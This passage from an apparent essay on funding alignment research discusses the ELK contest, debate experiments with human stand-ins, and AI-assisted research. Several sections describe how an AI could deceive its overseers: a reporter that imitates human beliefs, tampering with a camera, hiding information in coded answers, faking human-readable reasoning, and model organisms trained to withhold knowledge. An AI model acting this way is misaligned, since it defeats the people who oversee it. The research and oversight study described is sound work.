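So the first few additional leaders help a great deal, and after that they hardly help at all.

Other commenters thought that most approaches fail, and that nobody knows which ones will until someone tries them. In that case, new people help even if they never work together, because they raise the chance that someone is trying an approach that works. Failed attempts also show later researchers which directions to avoid. Perhaps Soares's failures had more to do with management than with alignment, since good researchers are rarely also good at running large projects.

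These replies favor paying independent researchers who have their own ideas, which fellowships mostly don't do. A fellow who picks a mentor's project adds labor to an existing direction, and Soares thinks that kind of help is worth about a factor of two. One commenter found that most people interested in the field have their own research intuitions but believe they must fit someone else's idea of safety research to get paid. Grants to outsiders such as Bergemann and Morris are closer to what the replies recommend, but nobody knows yet whether such projects will help with alignment.

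### Serial and parallel work

Soares thinks alignment needs a lot of serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before, unlike parallel work, which many people can do at the same time. In another toy model, he supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four serial chains, each of which takes one person 25 years. The whole project therefore takes 25 years with either 184 people or 10,000.

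If dangerous AI is 26 years away in this model, the researchers finish just in time. Bringing the AI forward by two years is then fatal, even if doing so somehow completes all 900 years of parallel work. Soares was criticising researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that alignment will be easier to study with a more capable system. He argued that even if many more people turned to alignment at that point, they would have very few years left to work on it.

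He considers observations of existing models the most parallel part of alignment research, since many people can make them at once. Work that needs new concepts is the least parallel. Einstein needed years to arrive at general relativity, and having many assistants would not have helped much. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation to grow up with a half-right theory before anyone can see what is wrong with it.

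A fellowship of twelve weeks or four months is long enough to test a model's behaviour, but not to rebuild the foundations of a subject. The fellowships therefore mostly produce the work that Soares considers less scarce. MATS offers some fellows an extension of six months or more, which helps a little. Resolution can better support long projects, and it is recruiting both theorists and experimentalists.

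Several commenters doubted that alignment is as serial as Soares believes. One noted that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering often speeds up dramatically in wartime, when governments assign many more people to it. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve, but that an enormous number of engineers could help once somebody works that out.

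Another commenter suggested that bootstrapping might not need a complete theory of alignment. Practical know-how could suffice, as long as it stays good enough to align the next model, and most of the research could then be done in parallel.

The same dispute came up again in 2026 under *PSA*. One commenter argued that almost every science since the 18th century grew by trial and error and that theory usually came much later, though they conceded that general relativity was an exception. Another objected that trial and error is no use for a system that kills everyone when the first trial goes wrong. Both can be right about different systems. Researchers can experiment safely on today's models, but they can't test whether the results will hold for a superintelligence.

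If much of the work is serial, paying people now becomes more urgent, but hiring in bulk becomes less useful. A funder would gain more by paying four people to start this year than by paying four hundred to start in ten years. An AI's speed would also be hardest to replace with money on serial work. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in six months. But a weak AI might spend those six months without finding the next idea, and any experiments would take as long as before.

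### Pay people now or wait for AI?

A funder who expects AI to do most alignment research within a few years might prefer to save the money and buy AI labor once it is cheap. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, traces the disagreement over whether to wait to two simple models.

In the additive model, human and AI research count toward a single total, and alignment is solved when that total is large enough. Suppose people produce 100 units of research before capable AI arrives, and AI then produces 900. Doubling the human effort raises the total from 1,000 to 1,100. Twice the money produces 10% more research, so waiting looks sensible.

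In the multiplicative model, people eventually manage AI researchers, much as a professor supervises graduate students, and what the managers have learned determines how much useful work they get. Suppose each of the 100 units of human groundwork lets AI produce ten units of results. The total is again 1,000, but doubling the groundwork now raises it to 2,000. Anyone who waits for AI therefore loses ten units of later research for every unit of human work they don't fund.

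Neither model can be exactly right. With no human groundwork, the additive model still gives 900 units and the multiplicative model gives zero. Which is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of groundwork. A finished experiment mostly adds one more result to the total, especially if an AI could have run it in an afternoon. Learning to recognise a misleading result is worth more as the number of results grows. One reader of the post reported getting value from language models only on questions where they almost knew the answer already, because they could then tell good answers from convincing wrong ones. This fits the multiplicative model, though it describes the language models of 2025, and better ones may need less supervision.

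Another reader accepted that supervision matters, but preferred working on scalable oversight, which would let developers use more capable AI at the same level of risk, to studying a particular problem in order to supervise AI better on it. The reader argued that oversight would help with everyone's problems and that human expertise would not be the bottleneck for long. The post's author replied that nobody can measure the level of risk scientifically, so "the same risk" means little until more basic research is done. The reader suggested asking instead whether a company's safety team is equally worried by both plans. This test is practical, but it relies on the safety team having good judgement, which the author wanted people to develop by doing research.

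Leike had a more basic reason to rely on AI. In *Alignment MVP*, he pointed out that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that fully solving alignment may be beyond them. If so, no amount of hiring would be enough, and the sensible goal for people would be to build an AI that can take the research further.

A comment on that essay, probably by Christiano, agrees that weak AI helpers are extremely important but gives several reasons to do alignment research before they arrive. AI systems may be better at causing trouble than at alignment, and so become dangerous before they have solved it. They may also remain bad at certain parts of the research, which people will then have to do. It may be hard to tell what counts as progress, and people who are good at alignment are more likely to know what to look for and can train AI researchers accordingly. Some work may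 have to come early because later work builds on it, as Soares argues, or because the field can't absorb a large investment without preparation. Finally, alignment may turn out to be impossible, and the earlier people find that out, the more time they have to avoid building dangerous AI.

Only some of these reasons support hiring many people. Training an AI to recognise progress might take a few dozen excellent judges, and a proof that alignment is impossible might come from one person. The commenter considered doing alignment research directly about as important as making sure that early AI systems can do it well, and noted that the two overlap because people who work hard on alignment also learn how to automate it.

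The reader who favored oversight also proposed a list of what to fund before AI can do most research. Oversight comes first, because developers need it to use AI safely for research. Next are problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as very conceptual questions and policy. Last are problems that AI can't help with much today but could after a few years of human work. The reader's example is the theory group at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit pursuing Christiano's research programme. If the group turned a vague question into a precise one, AI could take over much of the remaining work.

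## A prize for alignment ideas: the ELK contest

A prize pays only for ideas that the judges like, while grants and fellowships pay for researchers' time regardless of the results. A prize is therefore a more direct test of whether paying people produces insights. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when the people asking can't check the answer.

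### A diamond, a camera and two kinds of reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many traps, locks and sensors that no person could operate them well. The AI considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one. A model of human judgement then picks the predicted video that people would like best, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to it.

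Some of those actions might let a thief leave a convincing fake, or put a picture of the room in front of the camera, so that the video would look perfect. But the AI could hardly have predicted that video without working out that the diamond would be gone, so its internal state would contain information its owners don't have.

An obvious remedy is to ask the AI. The developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

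| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trap stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The developers can't train on perfect fakes, because they would mislabel them. If a few mislabeled fakes got into the training data, the human simulator would score better than the honest reporter.

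Better data would solve only part of the problem. The developers could ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video with what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates the people watching, but not one that imitates a person thorough enough to check for every trick a human operator could think of. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

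The Center studies training strategies by playing a game. A builder suggests a strategy, and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which the strategy would produce a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer despite having access to the right one. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely. The Center wants strategies that work even in the worst case because one that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, when there may be no time to invent another. Players can also go through many rounds quickly because they work on paper and don't need to run experiments.

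### What $274,000 bought

Under the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem, as long as it withstood every counterexample the Center had published so far. The Center offered $50,000 for a strategy it hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. It also paid for ideas it had already had, because one aim was to help outsiders understand the problem well enough to work on it.

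According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, at a cost of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The same money would have paid for about a year and a half of a MATS fellow's research, at about $177,000 a year.

Entries didn't take long to write. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, a member of the Center's board with almost no formal technical education, encouraged others to take part. He spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem and came up with proposals that would have won $15,000 if board members had been eligible. One experienced researcher came up with a proposal in an hour after spending about five hours with the report. If we guess that the average entry took 25 hours, the Center received almost 5,000 hours of work, or about two and a half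 working years, in under two months.

This supports premise 2 of the pay-people-now argument, at least for a problem that someone has already described carefully. But the contest partly paid for the spare time of people already in the field. Karnofsky had often discussed AI safety with Christiano, and several other winners, such as Victoria Krakovna and Abram Demski, were already alignment researchers.

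### A winning proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest award listed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. His strategy relies on one kind of reporter changing its answers more smoothly than the other.

Suppose a thief tries to raise a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in place. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on. By the tenth attempt it goes up so fast that the movement fits between two frames of the video. Almost nothing about the world has changed since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers as before. A human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then abruptly reports it safe, because a person watching can no longer see the screen go up.

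The developers could therefore penalise a reporter in training whenever its answers change a lot but the world changes only a little. The natural way to measure how much the world has changed is by how much the AI's internal state has changed, which the developers can access directly.

The Center's counterexample is an AI that stores its picture of the world as a set of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one sentence barely alters the set but can reverse the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer completely, so the penalty could be larger for it than for the human simulator. The builder can respond by training the AI to represent the world more smoothly, but small changes in the world itself sometimes have large effects. For example, a slightly harder push can send a ball over an edge when it would otherwise have stopped just short. The Center had neither seen nor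 found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

Most other entries failed in a similar way. They penalised something human simulators would normally do, and the Center described a simulator that avoided it. The most popular idea was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI, for instance one that has to guess the first AI's internal state, because honest answers ought to be informative. But a dishonest reporter could pass on the same information in code, through its choice of answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

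The entries also overlapped heavily. The Center credits the six main prizewinning strategies to 29 people or teams, counting Karnofsky twice, and 16 of them had the idea of helping a second AI. The Center had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised that the proposals were so similar. The 150th entry therefore probably added much less than the first few. We would expect this overlap if the problem is insight-limited, because paying for more attempts would often produce the same ideas again. But the evidence is weak, because the contest was short, the prizes were small compared with a year's salary, and everyone started from the same report, whose sample strategies may have led them in the same directions.

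### Where the problem stands now

ELK is still unsolved. The Center had warned entrants that better training data probably wouldn't be enough, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the people or systems that evaluate an AI's answers make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method also doesn't favor any AI over another that is equally capable, it may produce one that simulates its evaluators instead of an honest one. If the evaluators do make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every fully capable AI will simulate its evaluators.

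The theorem about perfect feedback shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internals as well as its answers, and most of the winning entries were attempts at such methods.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, still call ELK a key problem in AI safety. They trained models to withhold knowledge when the models think the overseer doesn't know the answer, and to resist attempts to extract it, so that researchers can test elicitation methods on them. Mary Phuong, a co-author, was among the 2022 prizewinners.

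### A client who understands the problem

The Center could sort 197 proposals because its staff knew how to look for counterexamples. But they admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and they had no time to correct their mistakes. A counterexample shows that a strategy can fail, but a strategy may still be flawed even if no one has found a counterexample yet. A correct proposal would therefore have been much harder to recognise than the incorrect ones were to reject. Prizes for mathematical proofs largely avoid this difficulty, because checking a proof can establish that it is correct.

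In 2026 the Center launched a contest that relies less on judgement. Entrants write programs that estimate how strongly each neuron in a randomly generated network responds on average, and a leaderboard ranks the programs by score. The prizes will total at least $100,000, according to the Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. But the Center also wants to understand why the best methods work, which the score doesn't measure. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* therefore describe two more prizes, of $10,000 and $20,000, that the Center will award at its discretion. The Center is less interested in opaque code that a language model has optimised.

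Wentworth's essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* suggests how the ELK contest might have gone if its sponsor, like the client in his comedy sketch, could neither choose an expert nor notice failure. He quotes the programmer Paul Graham on a similar problem: a car company can't make its cars beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because managers with bad taste can't tell which designers are great. Portfolios don't help them, and awards mostly follow fashion. An ELK sponsor who couldn't judge alignment research would have received many plausible documents and perhaps paid for the best-written ones.

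Wentworth also gives an example with an AI, in which someone asks GPT-3 whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. GPT-3 produces text likely to follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't planning to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Developers now train models to answer questions, which makes this mistake less likely, but Wentworth expected the real failures to be subtler.

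Better software could warn users about such mistakes, but its designers would first have to know which mistakes to expect. Wentworth therefore mainly advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to study alignment themselves. He thinks even partial knowledge helps, because a client who knows a little more will usually catch a few more errors.

### People outsource expert work all the time

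Several readers objected that, by this argument, Apple couldn't make iPhones, because Tim Cook couldn't design every part of one. Wentworth replied that delegation usually works because the manager could have done any single part of the job, or because the work is standard enough for other experts to notice when someone does it badly. Doctors, for example, can recognize bad work by other doctors, even though placebos easily fool their patients.

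His own example was an uncle in the septic business who hired someone to write an app to track customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. A reader pointed out that nobody needs to know how to program to see that. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle couldn't tell good developers from bad ones in advance, and couldn't afford to buy one app after another until he found a good developer.

A prize would have helped the uncle, because he could have paid only for an app that worked. Another reader generalized this, arguing that a non-expert can outsource any achievable task if the result is easy to check and the promised reward is credible. John F. Kennedy could have offered $500 million for a moon landing without understanding rockets, since anyone can see whether the astronauts land and come back. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody at the time had a standard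 method for testing treatments. ELK is closer to the vaccine, because if a reporter always says the diamond is safe, its owners can't tell whether it is honest.

The same reader pasted the ELK problem into ChatGPT in 2023 and asked for solutions. One suggestion was to have the AI explain its actions and then compare the explanation with the sensor data, which doesn't work if the AI has tampered with the sensors. The Center would have rejected that proposal immediately, whether a person or a machine had written it, but a client who had never considered that an AI could perfectly fake the sensor data might have paid for it.

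### How much easier is checking?

Even if checking a proposal is easier than writing one, as Wentworth's critics argue, it may not be easy enough for reviewers to catch nearly all the bad proposals.

In a 2022 forum discussion, a participant who was probably Wentworth asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page alignment proposal. He argued that only a tiny fraction of those that look good to a reviewer are also good, because working is a demanding extra condition. If so, a writer who aims only to please the reviewer will almost always produce something bad. Someone, probably Christiano, replied that the same would be true of a human writer. He thought that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but that good work rapidly becomes the easier way to pass when the review is long and the critics are well informed. Wentworth answered that human writers can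 observe their own thinking and show it to others, whereas an AI may think so differently that it would find it easier to fake a line of thought humans can understand than to actually think that way.

A hypothetical example shows why the quality of the review matters. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 proposals would work, and that a reviewer accepts nine of the ten. If the reviewer also accepts 5% of the bad proposals, or about 500, fewer than 2% of the accepted proposals are good. If the reviewer accepts only 0.1% of the bad ones, or about ten, almost half of the accepted proposals are good. Doubling the number of proposals doesn't change the share of accepted proposals that are good, so hiring more writers or running more copies of an AI doesn't help unless the reviewing is good.

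Leike made a similar point in the same discussion. A reviewer can safely reject some good proposals, because an AI can keep producing more, but must not accept bad ones. He doubted that people could be that reliable without help. He was more hopeful about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

### The same obstacle for people and AI

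A reader of Wentworth's essay noticed that its argument gives no reason to prefer human researchers to AI. If people can't recognise a good idea, a plan for humans to solve alignment fails as surely as a plan for AI to solve it. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth said that people's expertise isn't fixed, and that as they understand alignment better, they can check more of the work and so delegate more.

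This weakens both versions of the pay-people-now argument when research is limited by how well people can check the results. The practical version is that funders should hire people instead of waiting for AI, but a funder who can't judge the results has the same problem with human work as with AI work, apart from any errors peculiar to AI. The sceptical version is that the absence of buyers is a sign that the work isn't worth much, but buyers may also hold back because they can't tell what they would be getting, however valuable the work is.

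Paying people has one advantage here, because they may become good judges themselves. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 in the first round of the ELK contest and shared another $5,000, is now the Center's vice president of research. The contest may have had little to do with that, but one of its main purposes was to teach people about the problem.

Christiano, who has returned to lead the Center, now wants both people and AI to work on alignment. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says it is hiring someone to automate its technical work as quickly as possible. He also warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop", and that people may not understand AI solutions quickly enough to trust them. He thinks people could do much of the thinking before they have to make those judgements in a hurry.

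## People paid to play the part of an AI helper

The Alignment Research Center paid outsiders for ideas about getting honest answers from an AI. A more literal test of the argument for paying people now is to hire them to act as the AI helpers and see whether they make other people better at judging answers. Several groups tried this between 2018 and 2023.

### Why use people as debaters?

The best-known case for paying people to play the part of an AI helper is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, and Amanda Askell wrote it when both worked at OpenAI. The paper discusses a training method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person picks the winner. The developers train the systems to win, in the hope that honesty wins because an opponent can expose a lie. For example, someone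 asks where to go on holiday, and one AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person can see who won even if they had thought of neither point.

Debate only works if the judge is good enough. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability, but that AIs would learn to exploit the biases of judges below it. Nobody could test this with AI in 2019, because no system could hold such a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters too. Researchers could then learn about judges before AI could debate. The findings would probably stay useful, because "the algorithms may change; humans will not."

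The experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, with a plausible wrong answer and a few facts the judge can check. The liar must also avoid revealing that they are lying. In one informal trial, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could make the game a poor test of how an AI would behave by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people struggle to invent details that fast and an AI might not.

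In another trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson in the room misunderstood the question and believed the liar. For the next debate, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell worried most that human debaters would be poor liars, which would make debate look safer than it is.

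### Ought and the divided problem

Ought, a nonprofit lab started by Andreas Stuhlmüller, was already running related experiments on what it called factored cognition. The experiments tested whether a group can solve a hard problem when each member sees only a small piece of it. If so, people might be able to supervise an AI's work one small step at a time, even when nobody could check the whole.

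According to Ought's December 2018 progress update, a two-year grant of $225,000 helped pay for the project. Groups of seven to ten people met for seven one-hour sessions, and in six of those sessions they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. A participant usually had 90 seconds to answer one piece of a question or split it into smaller questions for others. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least an hour or two this way, so the groups finished only a few.

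Ought also tried a relay, in which each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next. After 47 hours of work on 40 puzzles, the participants had solved four. It was hard to say why they solved so few, because some of them couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either.

The early participants were mostly volunteers who knew the research, and Stuhlmüller planned to bring in contractors for longer experiments. In 2019 Ought switched from dividing up the work of answering a question to dividing up the work of checking an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to decide what a critic thought of an album but may read only 650 characters of the review. Two experts have read the whole review, and one of them is trying to deceive the judge. The judge can ask up to six questions. Both experts answer each one, and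 a different judge decides which answer is honest, perhaps by asking further questions.

One of these problems went on for more than two months and grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, but nobody reached an answer. Ought had expected participants to discover good questioning strategies by playing, but many of the strategies they tried depended on the rules of the game or on the texts being album reviews. Ought's staff decided that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to concentrate on the problem. So this part of the work was insight-limited, and more hours of paid play did little to advance it.

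The last detailed experiment was much simpler. In Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), employees made true and false claims about film reviews and supported each claim with a short argument and quotes. Another person chose quotes to undermine it. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed. The researchers collected 2,722 judgments. When the arguments had two levels, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones.

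That gives an accuracy of 69%, against 55% for judges who saw only the claims. But the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the data, and with another reasonable choice accuracy fell to 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also missed things that short quotes couldn't show. For example, several quotes seemed to support a claim that a film was about high-school activists, because the reviewer had called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but only the full review made that clear.

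Ought didn't publish a follow-up. The philosopher and programmer Wei Dai found the results in Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) inconclusive and asked in a comment what had happened. In 2021 Ought decided to build a product, which became Elicit, an AI assistant for finding and summarising scientific papers. Ought's staff said in a 2022 question-and-answer session that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the task or the method was the cause.

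Stuhlmüller has since said in Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research* that Ought could have run the same experiments on capable models if they had existed in 2017. That would have removed some difficulties, such as tired or confused participants, but probably not the problem of choosing a task.

### Debates between people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, recounts how a team at OpenAI took up Irving and Askell's proposal in late 2019. In early debates about physics puzzles, dishonest debaters escaped awkward questions by calling them ambiguous, so the team added rules that made debaters commit to precise claims. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano then described a harder problem they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't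 find the faulty step, so can't show it to the judge. This may be the most valuable result human stand-ins have produced. A small team found it with the help of a few contractors, well before language models could debate competently.

Researchers at New York University (NYU) and Stony Brook University ran larger tests. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, both with supporting quotes. The judges were 194 online crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose an answer. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a right answer and 50 cents for each judge they persuaded of a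 wrong one.

Judges who saw the quotes did better than judges who saw only the story. Adding the arguments didn't help, and accuracy was slightly lower than with the quotes alone. About a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they had stopped trusting the arguments or had ignored them from the start.

This research was cheap. Writers averaged about $21 an hour, and judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. At those rates, the roughly 2,900 published arguments and the judgments on them cost about $11,000, which is about a quarter of what MATS spends on one additional fellow. That total excludes fees, pilot studies and the researchers' own time.

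The arguments might have failed because neither writer could answer the other. The team therefore hired writers to add counter-arguments. It also kept only the better half of a new group of judges, who made one judgment before seeing the counter-arguments and one after, with up to five minutes for each. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) report in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that the judges were right 72% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 75% of the time without them, not a significant difference.

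*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar stories but changed almost everything else. The judges could not read the story at all. They questioned the debaters in writing and decided when to stop. Most of the 19 participants were experienced student debaters. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the team had hired "half of the NYU debate team". For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

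The judges reported how likely they thought each answer was, and the researchers scored them by

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges have no reason to exaggerate their confidence, because being confidently wrong costs a lot, and no reason to drag out the session.

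Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with a single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for adviser sessions, so judges who questioned a single adviser would on average have scored better by guessing straight away. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The result is only moderately strong (p = 0.04), and the team didn't collect all the data under the same conditions, because it added the adviser sessions partway through.

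Michael's result is compatible with the earlier failures because the studies asked different questions. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who can already skim the story and read the best quotes, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two biased experts are better than one when the judge has no other source of information. People supervising a very capable AI will often be in the same position as Michael's judges.

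### Did the human debates predict the AI ones?

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater, and the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with two AI debaters and 80% with one AI adviser. GPT-4 lied poorly, as Irving and Askell had worried people would. Judges were right more often when the AI adviser argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). The researchers expected debate to become more useful as models became more persuasive.

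That has happened so far. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models practised against themselves, and debate beat a single adviser by nine percentage points on both easy and hard questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people's judgments of claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had opinions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single AI adviser lowered it slightly.

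| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | freelance writers | 68–72%, depending on the type of question | 72–74%, quotes only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | freelance writers | 72% | 75%, quotes only |
| Michael and colleagues | mostly student debaters | 84% | 74%, one adviser |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80%, one adviser |
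| *Training Language Models to Win Debates*, hard questions | trained models | 66% | 57%, one adviser |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment* | AI models | 70% | 60%, one adviser |

The ten-point gap between human debaters and a human adviser is close to what researchers later found with AI. The agreement is partly luck, since the questions and judges differed. Still, a forecast based on the student debaters would have been more accurate than one based on GPT-4.

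The reason for the gap is less clear. Michael and colleagues thought debate helps because each side can attack the other's claims. The 2024 experiment, unlike the human one, also tested a version in which a separate adviser argued for each answer and the advisers never replied to each other. This gave most of the benefit of debate. Accuracy was 82.2% against 82.5% for debate on easy questions, and 62.0% against 65.7% on hard ones. A second round of debate didn't improve accuracy either. That fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that counter-arguments made no difference. Hearing both sides seems to matter more than the rebuttals, except perhaps on hard questions.

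More recent work uses debate in training, as Irving and Askell intended. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit there too.

The human experiment gave researchers a head start of only ten months, from Michael and colleagues' paper in November 2023 to the self-play result. Finding the obfuscated arguments problem was a better use of money, because researchers had years to work on it before they could have encountered it in AI debates.

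### Where people are poor substitutes

People can stand in for AI when the question is about the game's rules. A bonus for fooling the judge, a limit on quotes or a penalty for long sessions creates much the same incentive for a student as for a model, and the judge is a person in both cases.

Paid participants are worse at standing in for thousands of copies of one model. Someone who has judged one piece of an argument can't forget it before judging the next. Ought had to schedule its participants around this and throw out judgments from those who had seen too much, and Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story. A developer can start a fresh copy of a model for every piece. Copies also don't get tired. But they may all make the same mistake, so a vote among them is less reassuring than a vote among different people.

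Another difficulty is that an advanced AI might draw on several sciences at once, which no single person can imitate. The hired debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read a short story. Irving and Askell suggested hiring experts, but noted that a physicist may have had plenty of practice explaining the truth and very little defending a falsehood.

The largest gap between paid people and AI debaters is in training. Debate is supposed to work when both sides play as well as possible, so a fair test needs debaters who have searched hard for ways to cheat. Michael and colleagues admit that liars may have a winning strategy their students never found, and that a proper search for it may be practical only with AI debaters. Their participants argued 250 sessions in about seven months, a pace at which ten million sessions would take more than 20,000 years.

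Judging is much easier to pay for. Irving and Askell thought aligning a very advanced AI might take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. At the rates Parrish and colleagues paid, ten million quick judgments would cost a little over $4 million, though judges skilled enough to follow a difficult scientific debate would charge far more.

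## Training data: learning alignment research from what people have written

Paying people to imitate an AI helper is one way to prepare for automated research. Another is to pay people to do research that a future AI can imitate. The case for this, the data argument, has four steps:

1. A language model learns a task mainly from examples of people doing it.
2. Few good examples of alignment research exist.
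3. The most direct way to get more examples is to pay people to do alignment research.
4. So the amount of help AI can give depends on how much good research people have already done.

The training-data argument is that AI will be of little use for alignment research without people's written work to learn from. It differs from the pay-people-now argument, which is that people could replace the AI. Someone can accept the training-data argument and still expect automated research to be enormously valuable. If so, human research now is worth more, as in the multiplicative model of AI help.

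In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. According to *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, a very large model trained this way becomes extremely good at predicting people with IQs of 50 to 150, but not someone with an IQ of 1,000, because nobody like that wrote any of the text. By the same reasoning, a model can't learn a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) by imitation if nobody has written one.

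But it's unclear from step 1 how many of the examples have to be about alignment. Models are also trained on a lot of mathematics, philosophy and machine learning, and much alignment research applies those subjects to new questions. If skills transfer as well in models as they do in human recruits, the shortage of alignment examples matters much less than step 2 suggests.

An alternative to step 3 is to let AI write the examples. The "Bitter Lesson" essay proposes a vast artificial dataset in which every AI character behaves well, and predicts that AI will help with most of the writing. That could work for good behaviour, which people can usually recognise, but for research someone would still have to separate the good examples from the bad ones.

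### How much is there to learn from?

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues tried to gather the field's writing in one place. They collected research papers, Alignment Forum posts, newsletters and transcripts of recordings, totaling about 53.5 million words, or 89 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person could read all of it in less than two working years. GPT-3, released two years earlier, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many.

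The team found that the field had grown quickly between 2012 and 2022. To see how it divided up, they used software that turns each title and abstract into a point on a map, with similar articles close together. The points formed five groups, which the team labelled after skimming the articles:

- aligning agents that act in an environment
- aligning tools such as language models
- the conceptual foundations of alignment
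- learning what people value
- governance

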